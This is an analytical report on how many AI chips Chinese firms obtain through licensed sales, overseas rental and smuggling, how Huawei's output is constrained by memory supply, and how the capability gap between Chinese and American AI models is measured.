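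China's largest internet companies used this route openly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, nearly as much computing power as all the H200s that Grunewald thinks have reached mainland China. Some contracts run for five to seven years, so the November 2026 rule on renting affects computing power that Chinese firms have already reserved.

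Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones and got no figures, so it estimates the total. It adds up known and reported projects, including a large ByteDance cluster run with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered deals. Its median estimate is 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

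King instead estimates a range, with a lower bound of 670,000 based on reported deals. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts those owned by Chinese firms, those owned by companies that do not rent out chips, and those in the cloud capacity used by leading American laboratories. That leaves about 9 million available to rent, but King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

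The usual mistake is to count an announced data centre as a working one, or to assume that a Chinese customer uses a whole site when it rents only part of it. Both errors make the count too high, while missing undisclosed deals makes it too low.

Chinese firms can probably use these chips for large training runs. Training needs fast links between the chips inside a data centre, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models this way. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips are much use for such runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. China's own limits on sending user data abroad, which a reader raised in a comment on the ChinaTalk article, are a more likely obstacle.

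### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's case shows how hard it can be to tell a rented chip from a smuggled one. The company was spun off from 7Road, a Chinese games business, and imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was legal if Megaspeed was really Singaporean, which is open to doubt. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security. When *New York Times* reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China.

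US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 and later that year, at the government's request, checked where the chips were. It found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips.

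Epoch AI's figure of 111,000 H100-equivalents for Megaspeed represents these 50,000 missing chips, most of which are probably B200s. Its model includes the possibility that none went to China. If Nvidia did find the chips in Southeast Asia, any that Chinese customers use should be counted as rented, not smuggled. The smuggling estimate would then fall, but the total available to Chinese firms might hardly change.

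The case became a scandal in November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China. The board soon brought him back. Two people who know the former Megaspeed executive told The Information, a technology news site, that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined, but the figure rests on two unnamed sources, and some of the chips may already be on the list.

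On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. McGuire questioned whether the listing covers chips made outside the United States, because it lacks a footnote that earlier listings of AI chip buyers carried. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the listing covers them.

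The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed probably matters more than the wording of the listing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, four government departments had wanted the listing for months, and it came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The listing may make spare parts harder to get, but it does not remove chips that are already running.

### Adding the three together

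Licensed sales of 463,000 H100-equivalents and 1,026,000 rented ones come to about 1.49 million. The total then depends on the smuggling estimate:

| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Total from abroad | Smuggled share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, low end | 290,000 | 1.78 million | 16% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 452,000 | 1.94 million | 23% |
| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | 2.15 million | 31% |
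| Epoch AI, high end | 1,600,000 | 3.09 million | 52% |

Smuggling alone can change the total by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and the uncertainty over renting can change it by 1.2 million. Even the highest total in the table is smaller than the computing power of the AI chips Google designs for itself, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts at almost 4 million H100-equivalents.

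Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents cuts the licensed total to less than a quarter but raises the smuggled total. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents corresponds to about 466,000 chips, because smugglers concentrate on the best ones. The average smuggled chip has about six times the processing power of the average licensed one.

The table greatly understates the capacity of the licensed chips for inference. If an H20 runs models about 20 percent faster than an H100, as the Institute for Progress estimated, then 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, instead of 224,000. The chips that Washington allowed may well have mattered more for serving users than all the smuggled ones.

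### Whether leakage counts as failure

By the median estimates, Chinese firms obtained about 70 percent of this foreign computing power without breaking any American rule. A strong model trained on chips rented in Malaysia shows that the rules did not cover renting. A model trained on legally bought H800s reflects where Washington set the threshold in 2022, and one trained on smuggled B200s reflects weak enforcement. The Chinese company had advanced chips in all three cases, so its results reveal little about what a tight control would do.

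*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects that installed American computing power in 2027 will be about six times what Chinese firms can use. The ratio would be twelve if the United States closed off renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. This projection assumes the enforcement works. It also concerns chips, so it does not show how much worse Chinese models would be.

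Critics reasonably reply that every real control leaks, and that a policy should be judged by the results it gets with the inspectors, allies and companies it actually has. CNAS, a think tank that wants stricter enforcement, concludes in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that smuggling has probably seriously undermined the controls. Supporters who blame every Chinese success on loopholes make their claim untestable, as do those who always blame delay.

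Tighter rules may also increase smuggling. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking H20 sales. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what H20 sales had supplied in an average quarter. Smugglers would have brought in some of those chips anyway, so any increase the ban caused was smaller than that total, but it would be a mistake to assume that smuggling stays the same when the rules tighten.

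The critics are right about the controls of 2022 to 2026. An assessment of whether those controls held China back should count every chip that got through, including the rented ones, because the policy as written and enforced let Chinese firms use them. The argument is weaker as a prediction about stricter rules. Some smuggling will continue under any rule, but renting, the largest of the three routes on these estimates, was large because Washington permitted it. A forecast for the November 2026 rule should therefore assume that renting falls, by an amount that depends on the licences granted, and that some of the lost demand moves to smugglers. Smugglers charge more and would have to bring in far more chips than before to replace the lost rentals.

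## Estimate China's own chip output and its total computing power

Chinese firms also buy AI chips designed in China, most of which are Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei does not publish production figures, and estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. Analysts estimate how many finished chips can be made from the silicon wafers that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can process. They most often find that output is limited by the supply of memory rather than processors.

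### From wafers to finished chips

A factory prints many copies of a processor on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts them apart. Each copy is a die, and the share of dies that work is the yield. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, combines two dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so its output has two limits:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

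SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Roughly 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer. SMIC does not disclose how many of its wafers become Ascend chips instead of phone processors and other products, or how many of the dies work. The example below assumes that 10 percent of the wafers become Ascend chips and 40 percent of the dies work.

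| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced wafers a year | 50,000 × 12 | 600,000 |
| Wafers for Ascend chips | 10 percent | 60,000 |
| Dies printed | 60,000 × 80 | 4.8 million |
| Working dies | 40 percent | 1.9 million |
| Chips the dies allow | 1.9 million ÷ 2 | about 960,000 |
| Chips the memory allows | 2.4 million stacks ÷ 8 | 300,000 |

The answer is 300,000 chips. The memory figure is based on another SemiAnalysis estimate, reported by McGuire, that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 of its two-die chips, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. Finishing 300,000 takes 2.4 million stacks of memory. Because the example uses that figure as an input, its result has to match the estimate, so it is more useful for showing how each input affects output than for checking the estimate. If SMIC doubled its yield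 to 80 percent, there would be enough dies for 1.9 million chips, but Huawei would still finish 300,000 unless it found more memory. Twice as much memory would let it finish 600,000, even at the current yield.

News of better yields at SMIC is therefore weak evidence of higher AI chip output as long as memory chips are in short supply. Yield does affect cost, however. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with a yield about a third as high.

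### The stockpile behind the 2024 and 2025 figures

TSMC, not SMIC, made the dies for many of Huawei's recent chips. It made about 2.9 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, which McGuire calls illicit because the rules barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. SemiAnalysis calculates that these dies are enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older single-die chip, and 1.05 million 910Cs.

The memory also came from abroad. Chinese firms bought roughly 11.4 million stacks from Samsung before the United States banned the sales, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. At four stacks per die, the Taiwanese dies need 11.6 million, which leaves almost no imported memory for the dies that SMIC makes. Huawei also has to share the memory with other Chinese chip designers. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues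 had already identified memory as the bottleneck in September 2025.

The stockpiles also help to explain why the estimates disagree. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. Design & Reuse says Huawei has enough dies for 805,000 chips but can't make that many because of the memory shortage. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 for 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. Anyone comparing estimates should check whether they count dies, the chips those dies could make, or finished chips.

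McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the dies in the 910B and 910C. If so, the Ascend chips sold up to 2025 show how well Huawei could design chips and obtain dies, but they show very little about what Chinese factories could make. A statistic that counts chips by brand, as figures for China's self-sufficiency in AI chips may do, would count these Taiwanese dies as Chinese output.

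SemiAnalysis expected the die stockpile to run out within nine months of its September 2025 report, so output in the second half of 2026 should be a better test of what China can make. In *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), an equity strategist says that by late November SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei has also been building its own factories. The Decoder reports that these could match SMIC's capacity in 2026, so a count based only on SMIC may be too low.

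China's memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, had a record year in 2026, but no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei ships memory under its own name without saying who makes it. In early December it asked prospective buyers of a coming chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own memory, which suggests that Huawei doesn't have enough (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei's researchers plan to present a memory design in February with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current generation, but the design is still far from mass production. Epoch AI expects China's growing memory output to be too small for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

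### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Supporters of the controls usually cite McGuire's December 2025 comparison for the Council on Foreign Relations. It found that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, measured by TPP, the metric used in the US rules. The gap would widen to seventeen times by the second half of 2027 if Huawei and the US chipmaker follow their published plans.

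Other sources support the figure of five. The 910C has about 80 percent of the H200's TPP, or roughly 12,700. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the best controlled Nvidia chip has 23.6 times the performance of the best uncontrolled one. If the uncontrolled chip is the H20, the controlled one has a TPP of about 56,000, or 4.4 times the 910C's. The gap is probably larger in use, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100.

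The seventeenfold figure depends on announcements. Epoch AI gets almost the same result, 17.5 times by 2027, but probably from the same company roadmaps, so its estimate is weak confirmation. Past trends make a gap of about that size plausible. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled every 1.43 years, or grown by a factor of 2.6 every two years. If Huawei's chips did not improve, two years of growth at that rate would widen a fivefold gap to thirteenfold.

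Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C. According to Epoch AI, the 950 has about half the performance of an H100, which would be a TPP of about 7,900. McGuire, who compared the chips by TPP, took the planned decline as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make strong chips without TSMC. But the 950 is faster at processing 8-bit floating-point numbers. Half an H100's speed at 8 bits is about 990 trillion operations per second. The 910C cannot process these numbers directly, so it handles them at its 16-bit speed of about 790 trillion. Epoch AI therefore calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip.

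McGuire expected the Ascend 960, the first Huawei chip to beat the H200, in the last quarter of 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei split the 960 into two chips in September 2026 and moved the training version forward by three quarters, to early 2027. A 960 that only equalled the H200 would have twice the TPP of a 950, so a seventeenfold gap measured against the 950 would shrink to eightfold or ninefold. When it announced the change, Huawei also admitted that its supply cannot keep up with demand, so the 960 may narrow the per-chip gap well before it adds much computing power.

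### Total output in 2026

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by making more of them and linking them together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system uses 72 chips. The 300,000 chips in the example above would therefore fill only about 780 CloudMatrix systems.

McGuire estimated the total computing power of each company's chip output by multiplying the performance of its chips by the number it makes. On his aggressive assumptions, which include two million Huawei chips in 2026, Huawei's total would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's that year and 2 percent in 2027. On his median assumptions, it would fall from under 3 percent in 2025 to 1 percent in 2027.

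Estimates for 2026 from other sources are in the same range. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, puts Huawei's production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1 to 2 percent of American production of about 6.89 million. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's similar B200 does, Huawei's output is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire's median case of a million Ascends, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, comes to about 650,000. His forecast has therefore held up and, if anything, was too high for Huawei.

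Other Chinese makers add relatively little to this. McGuire estimated that if Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, made the 300,000 chips it hoped to sell in 2026, they would equal 12 percent of the high-end estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, which it compares to the H20. At 0.15 of an H100 each, they equal about 15,000 H100s.

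### Whether the controls built up China's chip industry

China's chip output is low today, but it might have been even lower without the controls. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by a different team from Allen's, argues that the controls' main effect was to speed up the switch to Chinese chips and equipment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) also argues that they accelerated China's efforts to close the gap.

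China's government was funding domestic chipmaking before the US controls began. Its 2014 national chip plan came with a $26.1 billion state fund, according to Contrary Research, and CSIS puts total public spending since then at about $150 billion. The government wanted China to make 70 percent of its own chips by the end of 2025, but the share reached about 30 percent.

CSIS thinks the programme lacked willing customers. For decades the government pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they resisted because foreign ones were better. The controls gave them a commercial reason to switch, since a foreign supplier might have to cut them off at any time. Chinese toolmakers and chipmakers then gained large customers, and with them orders and experience that subsidies alone had not brought.

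| | Before the 2022 controls | Since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State investment | 2014 fund of $26.1 billion | third national fund of $47.5 billion, May 2024 |
| Chinese share of the country's chip-equipment market | 10 to 15 percent | 25 percent in 2024, 35 percent in 2025 |
| Demand | government pressure, reluctant buyers | purchasing mandates, fear of losing supplies |

(The size of the third fund comes from a newsletter, AI Central.)

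The rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment market is the strongest evidence for CSIS's view. The market was growing and many American toolmakers were still increasing their sales to China, so falling imports do not explain the rise. If the Chinese share went from at most 15 percent to 35 percent of a growing market, Chinese toolmakers' sales more than doubled. They had made little progress in the seven years of state support before 2022.

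It is harder to say how much of this growth the controls caused, because Beijing increased its own efforts over the same years. In 2024 it reportedly ordered telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 had also alarmed Chinese companies before the broader controls existed. CSIS says the gains in equipment probably reflect sales for mature chips, which mostly fall outside the controls. Companies making those chips were protecting themselves against rules that Washington might write later. That is still an effect of American policy, but it does not show whether China can replace the items now under control.

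China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022. The CSIS paper describes this fall as following the controls, but the first rule dates from 7 October, so the controls could have affected less than three months of that year's production.

The Asia Society takes the opposing view, that China's interest in self-sufficiency dates from 2014 and that the controls forced Chinese firms to use inferior substitutes at a critical time for the industry. For AI chips, this view fits the evidence better. Huawei's processors and memory improved fastest when they came from TSMC and Samsung, and its output now depends on memory that the United States stopped it from buying. Domestic output has also not replaced the lost imports. McGuire thought Nvidia might sell China three million H200s in 2026 without a cap. He estimated that these would be about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia makes, while Huawei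 makes less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia.

CSIS accepts that the controls have kept China from getting much beyond 7-nanometre chips and slowed the use of large AI models in the short run. Its argument is about the long run, and it cites signs such as a reported prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which former engineers of the Dutch manufacturer ASML built partly from old ASML parts. A prototype might lead to working production in a few years or in many. The controls have probably built up China's equipment and mature-chip industries faster than subsidies alone would have, while holding back its output of AI chips so far.

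Beijing is now directly guaranteeing demand for Chinese AI chips. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China. Those H200s have more total computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, based on the Hudson Institute's range of estimates. Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, but the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chips to reach 50 percent in 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a higher forecast. These shares, too, can rise while the total number of chips falls.

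### A total for China, and a ratio

The median estimates of licensed, rented and smuggled foreign chips came to 1.94 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's chips would add roughly 0.28 million to 1.05 million. The high end uses SemiAnalysis' figures of 507,000 Huawei chips for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, and assumes all were 910Cs, each equal to 0.8 of an H100. The low end keeps the 2024 figure but assumes Huawei finished only 200,000 chips in 2025, and that the chips from both years were all 910Bs, at 0.4 each.

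| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips, median estimate | 1.94 million | 1.94 million |
| Ascend chips, 2024 and 2025 | 0.28 million | 1.05 million |
| Total | 2.2 million | 3.0 million |
| Share from Huawei | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Rented chips make up 34 to 46 percent of this total. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent. This suggests that either the high column is more accurate or the estimate for rented chips is somewhat too large.

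The compute ratio is American computing power divided by the computing power available to Chinese firms. King put all AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 at 20 million H100-equivalents. If three-quarters of them are in the United States, the ratio is between 5 to 1 and 7 to 1.

The weak part is the three-quarters share, which comes from Epoch AI's public dataset of AI supercomputers. In early 2025, the dataset placed about 75 percent of the computing power it recorded in the United States and 15 percent in China. But it captures only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the computing power it is meant to cover, because many owners never announce what they have. If it captured 20 percent of American computing power and 10 percent of Chinese computing power, a true ratio of 6 to 1 would appear as 12 to 1. A list of known sites also doesn't show which Chinese companies rent sites abroad, such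 as in Malaysia.

Published ratios differ partly because they measure different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States an advantage of 9 to 1. Leaving rented chips out of the Chinese total above gives a ratio of between 8 to 1 and 13 to 1, so the gap could come from how the two counts treat renting. Ratios for one year's new chips are higher. If Huawei makes under 4 percent of what Nvidia makes, the ratio is more than 25 to 1, but new chips take years to change the ratio for all chips in use.

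None of these ratios measures the effect of the controls, because the United States might have had more computing power anyway. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which is close to the ratio of computing power. He thinks the Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot get chips. If he is right, most of the ratio is due to the controls, but much of it would exist without them if the Chinese companies would have spent less anyway.

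### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group projects the ratio under two American policies, counting rented chips in China's total. In the looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese output | 2030, strong growth |
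| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser policy | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The looser scenario starts slightly above the 6 to 1 that Rhodium expects if policy doesn't change, probably because, like the stricter scenario, it assumes that Washington blocks smuggling and unregulated renting. Rhodium considers blocking them necessary for any coherent policy, and thinks the most likely result is a muddle between the two scenarios.

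If American computing power is the same in both cases, a rise from 6 to 12 means that strict enforcement halves the computing power Chinese firms would have in 2027. Rented and smuggled chips make up between half and two-thirds of the 2025 total above, so a loss of half is a reasonable estimate if enforcement fully succeeds. It may be too high for the first year, because enforcement can end rental contracts, but smuggled chips and H200s already in Chinese data centres will keep running.

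Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms in 2030 have computing power equal to 6 percent of America's with weak growth in domestic chipmaking and 20 percent with strong growth. Under looser policy, the figures are 20 and 33 percent. A successful expansion of Chinese chipmaking therefore adds about as much to China's computing power by 2030 as a looser American policy, with each adding 13 or 14 percent of the American total.

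Rhodium's scenarios show how much it matters whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes. They treat the growth of Chinese output as a separate assumption, so strict enforcement does not itself cause strong growth. Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that it would. If they are entirely right, and China gets strong growth under strict enforcement but only weak growth under a looser policy, the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 either way, and strict enforcement gains the United States only a few years of a larger lead. If Chinese output would grow at the same rate under both policies, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a ratio of 17 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 when growth is weak, or 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 when it is strong. Huawei's memory supply is the best early sign of which growth path China is on. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds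 and colleagues, August 2026), an earlier Rhodium study, rated the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in both chips and cloud computing, but put their AI models level with China's.

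## Measure how far Chinese models trail American ones

In May 2026, a US government centre found that the best Chinese model was eight months behind. Three months later, Rhodium's study rated Chinese and American models level. Neither result is obviously wrong. The measured gap depends on which tasks are in the test, who chose them, and how the assessor converts scores into months.

### Three ways to score a model

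Arena is the best-known public leaderboard that ranks models by votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that users see. The Decoder gives its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic. With a 48-point lead, K3 should win about 57 percent of votes between the two.

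Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent for the gap in March 2026 also comes from a leaderboard. Caixin Global (2026) summarised the finding by saying that the gap had largely closed. Percentage gaps mean little on this kind of scale because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink every percentage gap without changing any prediction about who wins. At ratings of about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is 40 points, which gives the leader 56 percent of the votes. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7 percent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those earlier gaps look like differences in the share of test questions answered correctly, so the comparison probably mixes two units.

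The second method is to average several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its tests into an Intelligence Index that runs from 0 to 100, and decides how much each test counts. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the index in July 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In an agent task, the model works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser. Because of this weighting, scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

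The third method estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tasks together. It comes from the statistics of school exams, where it goes by the name of item response theory. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the simplest version:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit the results of 35 models. Because the fit accounts for difficulty, CAISI does not have to run every model on the same tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works similarly but also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability.

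### CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It gave the model 800 points, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The difference between the two models is therefore:

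1,260 − 800 = 460 points

460 ÷ 200 = 2.3 triplings

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 has about twelve times the odds of solving any given task. (CAISI later described the scale as tenfold for every 400 points, which gives about fourteen. The tripling is a rounded figure.) What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

| DeepSeek V4 solves the task | GPT-5.5 should solve it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
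| 10 percent of the time | 58 percent | 48 points |
| 50 percent | 93 percent | 43 points |
| 90 percent | 99 percent | 9 points |

Models that score alike on an easy test can still differ widely in ability. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored at least 96 percent on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which use advanced high-school problems. GPT-5.5 was far ahead on harder tests. It scored 78 percent to DeepSeek's 44 on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 79 to 46 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. It also led 71 to 32 on a set of hacking challenges, though CAISI ran only some of those on DeepSeek V4 and estimated its results on the rest.

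The twelvefold figure describes a single task in a fitted model, and someone who gives both systems a mixed day's work should expect a smaller difference. When the odds are computed from overall benchmark scores, the largest ratio is about five, on the hacking challenges. This excludes one mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, so the ratio has no finite value. The ratios from overall scores are smaller because each benchmark mixes in tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can solve.

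To convert points to months, CAISI looked for the American model about as capable as DeepSeek V4. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. American models had gained roughly 460 points in those eight months, or more than 50 a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4, 28 points either way, therefore equals only about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters far more, since on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier.

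### Objections to CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI likely has a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. It is unclear which way this would bias the result, since a large gap suggests that the controls work and a small one suggests that they need tightening. CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. It also published its formula and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench test, because CAISI keeps it private so that developers cannot train on it.

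The Decoder also objects that CAISI portrays the gap as widening, while Artificial Analysis' index showed a roughly constant one. The disagreement is partly about how to read a chart. CAISI wrote that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag. The blogger tomwong001 found in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* that the two countries' lines on the chart rise at similar rates, six to nine months apart.

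Commenters on a forum post by enraged_camel, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, complained that CAISI had left out two other strong Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and had ignored cost. CAISI did report cost, and found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The complaint about the missing models is fair, but there is a limit to how much including them could have narrowed the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.1's successor was about level with GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, and was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) of its time. Even if GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6 had already been that good, the gap on 1 May would have been nearly five months.

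A stronger criticism is that CAISI weights its five subjects equally, so abstract reasoning and hacking, where DeepSeek V4 was weak, count as much as science and mathematics, where it was close. In the July report, the gap seemed to have shrunk from eight months to six, since GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, about six months after GPT-5.2. Yet GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within the margin of error of each other on most of the tests given to both, including PortBench. CAISI had also dropped abstract reasoning from the suite, which may account for at least some of the two-month change.

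In the July report, CAISI tested three leading American models without the outer safeguards that block some requests from ordinary customers. This is reasonable for judging what each country can build, which is what matters for export controls, but the results overstate what a paying customer in either country can use.

### Looking back and looking forward

Epoch AI measures the gap for each day by taking the best Chinese model released so far and finding the last day on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and was never below four months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, released in March 2023.

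Under this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops at once. In late December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, so the gap was about eight months. On 27 January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored above o3. The next American model to beat was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the gap fell overnight from more than nine months to less than six. Measurements taken a day apart could therefore have shown opposite trends.

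The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average if a model counts as having caught up when its shortfall could plausibly be statistical noise, and by six months if it has to score higher outright. This is roughly a comparison of China with the United States, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI thinks it may have underestimated the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies do not always release their best models.

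All of these are backward gaps, which measure how long ago American models reached China's present level. The forward gap is how long China will take to reach today's American level. It is more useful for judging how long a lead will last, but it has to be forecast. The two gaps are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady rate.

scaling01 estimates both for Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was about 155.5, which falls between two OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March, so the backward gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward gap, scaling01 used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected users on 7 April and which scores an estimated 161. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year. At that rate the missing 5.5 points take almost five months from mid-July, so Moonshot would get there in December 2026, about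 eight months after Anthropic. scaling01's fitted line gives 23 December, or 8.6 months, and the line for all leading Chinese models gives March 2027, or 11 months.

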